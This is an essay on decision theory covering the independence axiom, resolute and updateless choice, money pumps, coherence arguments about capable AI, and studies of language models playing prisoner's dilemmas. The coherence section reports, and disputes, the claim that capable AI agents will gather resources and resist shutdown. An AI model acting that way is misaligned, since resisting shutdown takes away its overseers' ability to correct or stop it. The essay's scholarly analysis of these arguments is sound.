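A player who chooses afresh never gets to take the 5, because Column foresees that she would take it. Derek Parfit's hitchhiker faces the same problem. A driver finds him stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if the driver foresees that the hitchhiker will pay on arrival. Once the hitchhiker is in town, his only reason to pay is that he had planned to.

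Causal and evidential decision theorists agree about both stages of Row's problem. Before Column makes his forecast, both would want Row to be committed to reciprocating, because her commitment would lead Column to cooperate. After he has cooperated, both would want her to defect, since she can no longer affect his move or learn anything about it from her own. Whether to follow a plan or choose afresh is therefore a separate question from which of the two theories is right.

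Reciprocators can do better than players who choose afresh even if Column's foresight is imperfect. If he forecasts Row's response correctly with probability *f*, whichever kind of player she is, and acts on his forecast, reciprocators average 3*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 + 2*f*. Players who choose afresh average *f* + 5(1 − *f*) = 5 − 4*f*, which is lower when *f* is above two thirds. At 90% accuracy, reciprocators average 2.8 and the others 1.4.

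The example also shows that the derivation of the independence axiom assumes the agent's plan doesn't affect her chance of reaching her decision. In the two-branch tree, that chance was *a* under either plan. Here, if Column's foresight is perfect, Row faces a cooperator only if she would reciprocate. She ranks the plan to reciprocate best, so dynamic consistency requires her to cooperate when he does, but consequentialism requires her to take the 5. The two conditions conflict even though Row satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the axioms don't determine which condition she should give up.

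She could avoid breaking a plan by never adopting one she expects to break. Theorists call this sophisticated choice. A sophisticated player works backward from what she will want later, concludes that she would defect on a cooperator, and accepts a payoff of 1.

### Machina and McClennen

The economist Mark Machina rejected consequentialism in a 1989 article because he thought it begs the question against people who violate the independence axiom. In his view, a risk that someone has already run can properly affect what she wants next, even though the risk is over. In his example, a mother prefers to toss a coin to decide whether Abbie or Ben gets a treat, and Abbie wins. If the mother considered only the outcomes still available, she would have the same reason to toss again after every toss. Instead, she gives Abbie the treat, because Ben has had his chance.

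After the toss, Machina's mother wants Abbie to have the treat, so she isn't acting against her wishes. A player who reasoned like the mother would prefer mutual cooperation to defecting on Column, given that Column had trusted her. But if his trust makes her rank R above T, then like the guilty player, she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Defending cooperation by a player who still ranks T above R requires a different argument.

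The philosopher Edward McClennen offered one in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Kendiukhov (2026), in *On The Independence Axiom*, describes McClennen's resolute chooser as someone who evaluates the whole tree in advance, picks the best plan and carries it out without re-evaluating it. A resolute Row would cooperate once Column has cooperated, which gets her 3 instead of 1.

In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley summarized an objection from Gustafsson. If Row still prefers 5 to 3 when her turn comes, she acts against her own preference by cooperating, which seems irrational for someone trying to get what she wants. If she no longer prefers 5 to 3, her preferences have changed, and that doesn't defend the preferences she started with.

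McClennen gives a pragmatic answer to such worries, arguing that agents who can keep to their plans do better by their own preferences than agents who can't. Row would rather be a player who gets 3 than one who gets 1, and she would still say so after Column has moved. A critic can accept this but reply that Column has already made the forecast, so the act of cooperating doesn't benefit Row, even though being the kind of player who cooperates did.

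Kendiukhov replied to Thornley that a resolute agent's preference was always about the whole course of events, so she neither changes it nor acts against it. This reply works well for the cautious agent with the urn, who never claimed to rank the sure £1,000 and the gamble apart from the rest of the lottery. It works less well for Row, whose table ranks T above R unconditionally. She could answer that her table ranks outcomes, and that "take the best outcome still available" is a further rule, which she rejects. Gustafsson's objection assumes that rule. But if Row rejects it, she has to explain in what sense she prefers 5 to 3 when she knowingly takes the 3.

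Binmore would probably say that a resolute reciprocator poses no problem for his argument. She cooperates when she knows that Column has, so his procedure assigns her a larger payoff for R than for T, and she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. But if someone offered her the same two outcomes with no plan in force, she would take T. The procedure therefore yields a single ranking only for players whose informed choices don't depend on their earlier plans.

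### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

David Gauthier applied similar ideas to the simultaneous dilemma in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with people she expects to cooperate, and to defect against everyone else. A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for her at the time. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell which disposition someone has.

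Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for one of her own kind and he exploits her with probability *q*. In all other cases both players defect. With the standard payoffs, the average results are:

- constrained maximizers: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
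- straightforward maximizers: 1 + 4*rq*

The constrained disposition has the higher expected payoff when *p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*). If half the population has it, *p* must be more than 2.5 times *q*. In that population, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constrained maximizers average 1.7 and straightforward maximizers 1.4. If *q* rises to 0.4, constrained maximizers average 1.6 and straightforward maximizers 1.8.

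A causal decision theorist who could choose her disposition before anyone assessed it would make the same calculation. Gauthier went further and argued that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. This is the disputed step. Parfit described a man who, when a robber tries to force him to open a safe, takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it doesn't follow that his actions under its influence are rational. Similarly, Row might be wise to become a constrained maximizer and still make a mistake each time she cooperates.

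Gauthier later narrowed his claim. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that an agent should carry out a plan only if she expects to do better by carrying it out than she would have done had she never adopted it. The reciprocator passes because she gets 3 and would otherwise have got 1. Someone whose threat has failed does not pass if carrying it out would hurt her too. This excludes some of the most alarming consequences of following plans, but it doesn't answer Parfit's objection, because a critic will still ask why Row should compare her 3 with what she would have had without the plan, when she could have 5.

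### Choosing policies without updating

One commenter on Kendiukhov's essay disliked resolute choice because it requires a special moment at which the agent fixes her strategy. Updateless choice requires no such moment. An updateless agent ranks policies, which assign an act to every situation she might find herself in, using the probabilities she had before observing anything. She then follows the best policy, even if she never thought about it beforehand.

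The standard test case is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average. But when he asks for the money, the coin has already landed tails, and she will get nothing in return. An updateless agent pays. Under Gauthier's later test, she should refuse, since after tails she is $100 worse off than if she had never had the policy.

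The idea grew partly out of a problem with the independence axiom. In *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Wei Dai asked what happens when an agent is unsure where she is in the world, rather than what the world is like. In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine.

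Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, each is equally likely to be the one, and you and your copy will press the same button. Then A and B each succeed half the time, and C always succeeds. But if you don't know whether you are the original, pressing C looks like an even lottery between vaccine A and vaccine B. If you are indifferent between the vaccines, the independence axiom implies that you should be indifferent between C and the other buttons.

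Dai concluded that "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own, because its value depends on what the other person gets. If the outcomes instead describe what happens to both people, the conflict with the axiom disappears, but the probability of being the original no longer matters. So the example counts against applying the axiom to one person's share of an outcome, but not against applying it to complete outcomes, as Gustafsson's definition of an outcome requires.

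In the comments, Vladimir Nesov argued that the difficulty arises for every kind of uncertainty, and that the remedy is to rank whole strategies, so that there is only one decision. Another commenter thought that the agent in counterfactual mugging should keep her $100 because the game is over. One reply was that the case resembles trade between two agents, only one of whom will come to exist, depending on chance. If each can do more for the other's goals than for her own, then before chance decides, both can expect more by serving each other's goals. A different commenter wanted to keep the $100 and become trustworthy afterward, if more such encounters seemed likely. Nesov answered that the agent could have adopted any such rule before seeing the coin, as a conditional rule, and that whatever she does after seeing it follows from a conditional rule she already had. An objector could accept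 both replies and agree that it is best to have a rule of paying, but still refuse to pay once the coin has landed. Commenting on Kendiukhov's essay in 2026, Dai recalled that he wrote up updateless decision theory two months after his post, partly because of this discussion.

### Whether updateless agents violate the axiom

In a 2022 answer to the post *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant went further and called the concept of expected utility maximization a mistake. Every argument for it that he knew of assumes that agents who observe something stop caring about the worlds in which they would have observed something else. He thinks that reflectively stable agents, meaning those who wouldn't choose to change how they make decisions, keep caring about those worlds.

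Building on this, Kendiukhov equates the step Garrabrant rejects with the branch-by-branch evaluation behind the independence axiom, and suggests that the most reflectively stable agents may be those who violate the axiom. A commenter disagrees, arguing that an updateless agent may seem to violate independence if we look at her acts one at a time, but she obeys it when she chooses a policy and has a utility function at that level.

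Counterfactual mugging supports the commenter. The agent prefers losing nothing to losing $100, yet she prefers the policy of paying to the policy of refusing. These preferences don't violate the independence axiom. Each policy combines one of those two results with a result after heads, and the axiom applies only when the result after heads is the same for both. Here she gets $10,000 after heads if her policy is to pay after tails, and nothing if it is to refuse. The policy of paying is therefore worth $4,950 on average and the policy of refusing is worth zero, so an agent who prefers to pay is maximizing expected utility, assuming that her utility is proportional to money.

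Garrabrant's argument does weaken one of the reasons for accepting the axiom. An agent who never re-evaluates her options partway through a tree doesn't satisfy condition 3 of the derivation, so the derivation gives her no reason to obey the axiom. She could rank lotteries in any complete and transitive order and follow the policy whose lottery ranks highest. With Allais's urn, for example, the cautious agent could keep to the sure £1,000. So updateless agents are free to violate the axiom, but being updateless doesn't require them to.

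For the dilemma with a foreseen response, it makes no difference which they do. If Column's foresight is perfect, each of Row's plans has a certain result, so anyone who ranks 3 above 1 ranks the plans in the same order.

| | Obeys the independence axiom | Violates it (squares her chances) |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the best plan** | Reciprocates and gets 3 | Reciprocates and gets 3 |
| **Chooses afresh** | Would defect, and gets 1 | Would defect, and gets 1 |

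Kendiukhov's main example of a resolute agent comes from ergodicity economics, whose supporters rank gambles by how fast wealth grows over time rather than by average wealth. In one repeated bet, a fair coin toss either adds 50% to the agent's stake or takes away 40%. The average gain is 5% a round, but a win followed by a loss leaves her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of what she staked. Someone who keeps betting everything will almost certainly be ruined in the long run, so an agent who cares about growth stakes only part of her wealth.

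Several commenters doubted that this agent violates independence. One argued that an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of her final wealth would bet the same way. Kendiukhov replied that the two agents bet alike only when gains and losses are proportional to wealth. When they are fixed sums, his agent is risk-neutral and the other isn't. Another commenter objected, more damagingly I think, that sticking to a plan isn't enough to violate independence, since expected-utility maximizers also stick to their plans. Kendiukhov needed a case in which his agent keeps to her plan even though she would choose differently if she were starting afresh, and he didn't give one. The cautious agent with the urn would have been a better example.

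### A dilemma between two outcomes of a coin toss

Prompted by Kendiukhov's essay, Leong devised a case in which an agent who ignores the other outcome of a coin toss loses whichever way the coin lands (*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2026). A perfect predictor called Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would do if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. Omega then explains all this, tells you how the coin landed, and asks you for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope. If the prediction is that you would have refused, Omega does $1 million of damage to you.

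The table shows what each policy costs, with the loss after heads first and the loss after tails second.

| | Pay after tails | Refuse after tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay after heads** | $1, $1 | $1,000,001, $0 |
| **Refuse after heads** | $0, $1,000,001 | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 |

These losses have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma between you after heads and you as you would have been after tails. Refusing saves $1 whatever the other does, but if both refuse, each loses $1 million. Someone who would refuse after either result does worse than someone who would pay, however the coin lands, whereas in counterfactual mugging a person who refuses after tails at least keeps her $100. Paying also passes Gauthier's later test, since someone whose policy is to pay loses $1 instead of $1 million.

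One commenter refused to pay, arguing that the other outcome of the toss didn't happen, so no one would be punished. Others pointed out that Omega would then correctly predict a refusal after the other outcome, and would punish the commenter in this one. Another commenter thought it mattered that Omega is extorting money, since people who give in to extortion invite more of it. Leong stipulated in reply that no one will ever know and that Omega will never do anything like it again. A third asked whether perfect prediction is possible when the agent might be trying to predict Omega. Leong suggested a time limit for deciding, and the commenter replied that the case would then be about imperfect reasoners.

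Paying is compatible with consequentialism in decision trees, although Leong hoped to "explode" it. After the coin lands heads, the damage can still either happen or be avoided, depending on what is in the envelope. An evidential decision theorist will regard her payment as evidence that she would also have paid after tails, and therefore as evidence about the envelope. If paying raises her probability of avoiding the damage by more than one in a million, she should pay, even if she doesn't care about anything that can no longer happen. In counterfactual mugging she has no such reason, because paying after tails doesn't improve any outcome that is still reachable.

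Kendiukhov made a similar point when Leong described the case to him. Because Omega's prediction links the two outcomes of the toss, he thought the case belonged with Newcomb's problem and was more a challenge to causal decision theory than to the independence axiom. A causal decision theorist will answer as she does in the twins' dilemma. She will say that the envelope is already sealed, so refusing saves her $1 whatever it contains. She can add that she would have committed to paying if she had been given the chance before the toss.

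## Whether coherence arguments inherit the gap

Some writers on artificial intelligence think that capable machines will come to satisfy the expected-utility axioms even if nobody designs them to. Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to spread it. In outline, it runs:

1. An agent that violates the axioms is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none.
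2. Sufficiently capable artificial agents won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable artificial agents will behave like expected-utility maximizers.

This is known as a coherence argument. Its supporters often add that such agents will pursue goals, gather resources and resist attempts to shut them down. Someone who accepts the usual account of the prisoner's dilemma might add that these agents will also defect against each other. Neither claim follows from the argument alone.

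### A pump for cyclic preferences

Support for premise 1 comes from money pumps, which are series of trades that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson begins with a story about a candidate for a university job in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because of the prestige, but she prefers C to A because it pays much more. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and takes a $20 bribe each time. She ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less.

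She could have avoided this by looking ahead. If she knows that the dean will offer exactly these three swaps, she can foresee that she would accept the last one. Accepting the second swap would therefore bring her back to A with less money. She would rather keep C, so she stops after the first swap.

Gustafsson therefore uses a different series of offers, which works even on people who look ahead. The candidate holds A, and the offers stop as soon as she accepts one.

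- The dean first offers to let her keep A for $20.
- If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B at no charge.
- If she refuses again, he offers to swap A for C at no charge.

She reasons backward from the last offer, which she would accept because she prefers C to A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between B and A minus $20. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays, although she could have kept A and the $20 by refusing all three offers.

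### A pump for violations of independence

The cautious agent who squares her chances has no cyclic preferences, but she violates the independence axiom, and a similar scheme works on her. Suppose she has a ticket for Allais's urn that pays £1,000 whatever the color. If the ball isn't red, a dealer will let her exchange the £1,000 for the same gamble on green as before. Before the draw, he offers to cancel this option for £5.

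She knows that she will take the gamble if the ball isn't red, but before the draw she values that plan at only about £987. Paying the dealer leaves her with £995 for sure, so she pays. She could have had £1,000 for sure by refusing both offers.

Both pumps rely on assumptions about the agent and the exploiter, most of which Gustafsson states:

- The agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, and the exploiter knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. Losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.
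- She looks ahead and trusts herself to choose rationally later, at least at points she can reach without first choosing irrationally.
- At each point she considers only what is still reachable, which rules out resolute choice.
- If she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it after some small loss.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If certain preferences would force her to choose irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational even if that situation never arises.

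A further assumption, left implicit, is that neither the offers nor the color of the ball depends on a prediction of what the agent will do. The chance of a red ball is 80% whether or not she pays the £5, and her decision gives her no evidence about the color. Causal and evidential decision theorists therefore agree on the value of each of her plans, so these pumps give no reason to prefer either theory.

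### From avoiding losses to the axioms

The pump with the urn works against someone who prefers one lottery to another but reverses that preference when both are mixed with a third. It doesn't work against someone who becomes indifferent between the mixtures. To rule out that indifference, Gustafsson also assumes completeness, transitivity and a weak dominance principle. For continuity, he finds only an argument that is "almost a money-pump argument".

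Elliott Thornley objects more generally that no theorem establishes premise 1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey theorems link axioms to expected utility but don't concern losses. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses from bets, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not her preferences. The complete class theorem shows that undominated policies maximize expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps connect the axioms with losses, but they rely on assumptions that one can reject.

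Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between an apple and an orange. If she were indifferent, adding a penny to the apple would make her prefer the apple. If she still has no preference with the penny added, she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, and she violates completeness.

Such an agent might swap an apple and a penny for an orange, and then swap the orange for an apple without the penny. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a penny. Her preferences don't force her to make both swaps, however. Thornley points out that she can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If her strict preferences are transitive and she looks ahead, this rule never makes her act against them. If every option still to come were worse than the one in front of her, she would foresee this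 and wouldn't turn that one down.

An agent who follows this rule avoids every money pump used to argue for completeness, yet no single utility function represents her preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and the stronger forms of independence rely on completeness, so they don't apply to this agent.

Gustafsson considers a similar rule, on which an agent keeps to her plan unless she prefers to abandon it. He agrees that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required following this rule, but he doesn't think it does. He would say that once the apple and the penny are no longer available, the agent has lost her original reason for refusing the apple alone. This may be a good answer about what rationality requires, but it is weaker for artificial agents, because a capable machine could follow the rule to avoid losses even if breaking it wouldn't be irrational.

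Some of Thornley's critics thought he had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the term covers any proof that agents who avoid a certain kind of self-defeating behavior have a certain kind of consistency. Thornley answered that a theorem on this looser definition may be true but won't support the conclusion about capable agents. Another critic argued that an agent who follows Thornley's rule will look as if she has complete preferences, because her past choices settle her later ones. Thornley replied that the coherence argument is supposed to predict how agents will behave, so its supporters must first specify what the agents' preferences are about.

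A third critic asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent with incomplete preferences, and suggested that without one, you might as well say the theorems don't apply to a rock. Thornley answered that a rock can count as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. He also described an agent that has a preferential gap and could be arbitrarily powerful. His example shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training would produce one.

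The outcome of this debate matters less for the dilemma. As the case with several utility functions showed, a player with incomplete preferences still defects if she thinks Column is equally likely to cooperate whatever she does. If she uses conditional probabilities and expects a match with a probability above each function's threshold, all the functions favor cooperating. So she faces the same question about her probabilities as a player with complete preferences.

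### From the axioms to goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2018. He argued that a machine can maximize expected utility without pursuing goals in any ordinary sense. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximizes expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to every complete history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. We can construct such a utility function for any behavior, so we can't predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function.

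The trick also works for the job candidate. If she enjoys trading contracts with the dean, paying him $60 for three trades might be exactly what she wants. We can call her exploited only if we assume she cares about the contract and the money, not the trading itself. Gustafsson makes such an assumption explicit. He treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and he thinks it irrational to care for its own sake about whether one has been pumped. An engineer can't assume a machine's preferences will satisfy this restriction.

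Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied to Shah in 2021 that coherence arguments still describe a pressure toward goal-directed behavior. If an agent already cares about things in the world but has conflicting preferences, it gets less of what it cares about, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. This seems right for agents that start with preferences about the world, but it doesn't show whether a particular machine will have them, so it doesn't answer Shah's point about the robot.

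Shah's trick can also represent Row as a utility maximizer whichever move she makes. To predict her move, we need to know which outcomes she cares about, and in the dilemma the payoff table supplies this information.

### From the axioms to defection

Suppose now that the coherence argument succeeds and Shah's objection has an answer. Capable agents then obey all the axioms and skillfully pursue the outcomes they care about. Suppose these outcomes have utilities of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the dilemma. Ada and Bea both fit this description, but Ada cooperates and Bea defects. The dean can't pump either of them because neither has cyclic preferences, and the dealer with the urn can't because both obey the independence axiom. Like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the coherence argument doesn't specify the act-to-lottery map.

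Premise 2 doesn't fill this gap, because in the dilemma it favors defection only if we have already decided to use Column's moves as states. Capable agents avoid dominated strategies, and cooperating looks like one because it gives Row less than defecting in both columns. But in the twins' dilemma, Row's choice is evidence about Column's move, so evidential decision theorists reject the comparison within columns. Premise 2 is uncontroversial in money pumps because the agent with the urn gets £5 less than she could have had whatever the color of the ball, and everyone agrees that her choice neither causes the color nor is evidence about it.

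Gustafsson says in a note that both players in a prisoner's dilemma will defect, but he relies on dominance reasoning, "holding the other player's move fixed". His money pumps don't justify holding that move fixed. The note answers the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compared an agent's earlier and later selves to the two players. If both players can be rational and still reach an outcome that is worse for both, then perhaps an agent who loses money over several trades can be rational too. Gustafsson replies that the players have different preferences, while the successive selves in his pumps share preferences and know what earlier selves have done, so they should be able to coordinate.

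This reply defends the money-pump arguments but doesn't apply to twins. Each twin wants the higher payoff for herself, so their preferences differ even if they think alike.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Ordinary money pumps don't depend on predicting the agent, but a pump that does might fill the gap. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a seller with two boxes, each priced at $1. The buyer can buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer can't randomize his choice in a way that she could not predict.

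The table shows the buyer's gain or loss for each prediction.

| | Predicted box 1 | Predicted box 2 | Predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buys box 1** | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| **Buys box 2** | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| **Buys nothing** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains the money only if the prediction was wrong, which has probability 0.25. His expected payoff is therefore 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An evidential decision theorist uses this figure and buys nothing.

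A causal decision theorist uses the probability he gives to each prediction before taking his own choice into account. If *p*₁ is his probability that the seller predicted box 1, and *p*₂ his probability that she predicted box 2, then box 1 contains $3 with probability 1 − *p*₁ and box 2 with probability 1 − *p*₂. Since *p*₁ and *p*₂ can't add up to more than 1, at least one is one half or less, so at least one box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 after its price. He therefore buys a box, but buyers like him lose 25 cents on average.

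His preferences over money and over lotteries can match the evidential theorist's. Both would refuse to pay $1 for a dice gamble with a 25% chance of $3. But they assign different lotteries to the act of buying a box, so this scheme, unlike the dean's or the dealer's, tests the act-to-lottery map.

A causal theorist might object that −$0.25 is an expected loss only if we use the conditional probabilities he rejects. To avoid this dispute, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier stage that leads to a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the boxes go on sale on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A causal decision theorist knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event and expects it to lose him $0.25, so he pays the $0.20, even though he would have lost nothing by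 refusing both offers.

Like the agent with the urn, he pays to prevent a choice he expects to make later. An evidential decision theorist would also pay on Monday if he knew that he would follow the causal theory on Tuesday, so the trouble comes from Tuesday's choice. The scheme can meet Gustafsson's condition that the exploiter know no more than the agent if a separate predictor fills the boxes and hands them to the seller, who never looks inside. The scheme violates only the implicit assumption of the ordinary pumps, because the boxes' contents depend on a prediction of what the buyer will do.

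### How a causal theorist could reply

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies. The simplest is that nobody could predict the buyer well enough, but the seller needs only a slight advantage over chance. If she is right with probability 0.6, she can put $2.40 in the boxes instead of $3. The box he buys then contains $0.96 on average, while he values at least one box at $1.20 or more. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who knows its source code can predict it perfectly.

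The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict. But under the standard causal theory, he never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing a box directly, so he might not toss one. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty the boxes if she sees one. Randomizing would then cause him to lose money, so a causal decision theorist would avoid it.

Another reply is that the case is too strange to matter as a fair test. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theorists themselves use to explain why their theory is needed.

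A causal theorist could also accept the Monday payment and say that agents often have good reason to see a choice differently at different times. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines him, for example, he would pay to commit to taking one box, because the commitment would affect the prediction. Afterward he takes both boxes, because he can no longer affect it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defense in Newcomb's problem but think it fails here, because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so the buyer loses no influence over the boxes between Monday and Tuesday.

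The remaining replies modify the theory. One requires a choice to be "ratifiable", meaning that it still looks best once the agent knows he will make it. No option passes this test. If he knows he will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and if he knows he will buy nothing, both boxes look worth buying. Another has the agent follow on Tuesday the policy he would have chosen on Monday. This avoids the $0.20 fee, but when there is only one decision, he still buys a box.

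A more promising change is to let the buyer consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by the least favorable. The range for each box includes probabilities at which it is likely to be empty, so he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and would defect against a twin. If he thinks the chance that Column cooperates could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, his worst expected payoff is 0.3 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. So one can accept that the boxes expose a flaw in the standard causal theory and still defect.

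But this change departs from standard expected-utility theory, which uses a single probability for each event. Judging options by their least favorable probabilities can also produce the choices in Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem, where people prefer bets with known chances. Gustafsson argues that someone who chooses this way can be money-pumped. If he is right, someone who adopts this rule to avoid losing money to the box seller could lose it to a different exploiter.

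Even without this change, the box case doesn't show that Row should cooperate. Neither box is better than buying nothing under every prediction, and the causal ranking of the boxes depends on which choice the buyer expects to make. Defecting ranks above cooperating whatever Row expects to do. Someone could therefore reject the causal theorist's choice to buy a box but accept the choice to defect. If the argument favors either move in the twins' dilemma, it favors cooperating, because it counts against the theory that most clearly supports defection.

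### Pumps for evidential decision theorists

Evidential decision theorists can lose money to predictors too. One example is the Evidential Blackmail problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). Suppose an investor may be about to lose $1 million to a scandal. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to ask for it. The investor knows that he writes only if there is a scandal or she would pay, but not both.

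Once she has received the letter, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential decision theorist pays. A causal decision theorist refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal.

Suppose there is a scandal in 10% of cases. People who would pay get the letter only when there is no scandal, so they pay $1,000 in 90% of cases. People who would refuse get it only when there is a scandal. Scandals are equally common in both groups, but the payers lose an average of $900 more. An evidential decision theorist who could choose a policy before any letter arrived would choose to refuse.

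Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge a similar difficulty in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Before looking, an evidential decision theorist would pay to commit herself to taking one box, because her commitment would be evidence that it contained the million. After seeing what is in the boxes, she would take both. They think this is easier to defend than the causal theorist's payment on Monday, because she gains relevant information between the two decisions. The same defense is available to the investor, who learns something when the letter arrives, but she still belongs to the group that loses more.

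If capable agents avoid every loss of this kind, they may follow neither theory in its standard form. But this doesn't follow from the premise that they avoid the ordinary money pumps alone. An agent whose environment contains no accurate predictors could follow either theory and lose nothing to these schemes.

### What language models do when told they are similar

Language models provide some evidence about how artificial agents reason in such cases. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model that it was between 0% and 100% similar to the other player, in steps of 10 points, and collected ten answers at each level. They also ran the game without mentioning similarity.

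In that baseline, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The similarity score changed this for most of them:

| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
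| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two moves at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

The 70% figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 is a rough estimate because it represents seven of only ten answers at that level. The contrast between models that always defected and models that always cooperated is much harder to attribute to chance.

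Kundu and colleagues also used another language model to classify the reasons the models gave in writing. Maximizing one's own payoff was an important reason for every model at every similarity level, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Arguments that similar players will choose alike became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Written reasoning may not show what produced an answer, but these results suggest that most of the cooperating models weren't simply being generous. But GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, as a causal decision theorist would.

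The models also interpreted the similarity score differently. Many treated 50% similarity as a 50% chance that the other player would make the same move. Most of these assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect, but a few assumed that it would do the opposite of what they did. With the standard payoffs, assuming defection favors cooperation when similarity is above one third, while assuming the opposite move favors it only above the usual 5/7. Two models with the same utilities could therefore make different moves at 50% similarity.

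To describe this behavior, Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy and neither would gain by changing it if the other made the same change with probability *b* and otherwise kept the original strategy. If *b* is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and if *b* is 1, the players choose the best strategy they could share. With the standard payoffs and randomized moves allowed, mutual cooperation is a similarity equilibrium when *b* is at least 2/3, and mutual defection is one when *b* is at most 1/4. They leave open whether the behavior is rational.

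Some of the cooperation came from poor reasoning even by evidential standards. In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score is no evidence of how the other player will choose, but only DeepSeek and Gemma generally treated it as noise. Even so, when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Some models also cooperated less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference instead of similarity, though the wording didn't change the evidence.

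### Answers to Newcomb-like questions

Other researchers have asked models directly about problems like Newcomb's. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to view EDT more favorably. They credit Oesterheld and colleagues with first establishing this trend in 2025.

In a comment on the post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. Seventeen remained after excluding those with a confounded design. Cooper thought that EDT, its updateless version and functional decision theory would all give the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for one of those alternatives can't explain the model's departures on those questions. Ordinary EDT differed from both alternatives on only two.

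Cooper counted 16 more responses to confounded questions about attitudes. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to act more like a causal than an evidential decision theorist, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counted as the causal answer. But someone who favors evidential decision theory could also think the assistant has no duty to warn the programmer. Including such questions probably makes the model look less evidential than it is.

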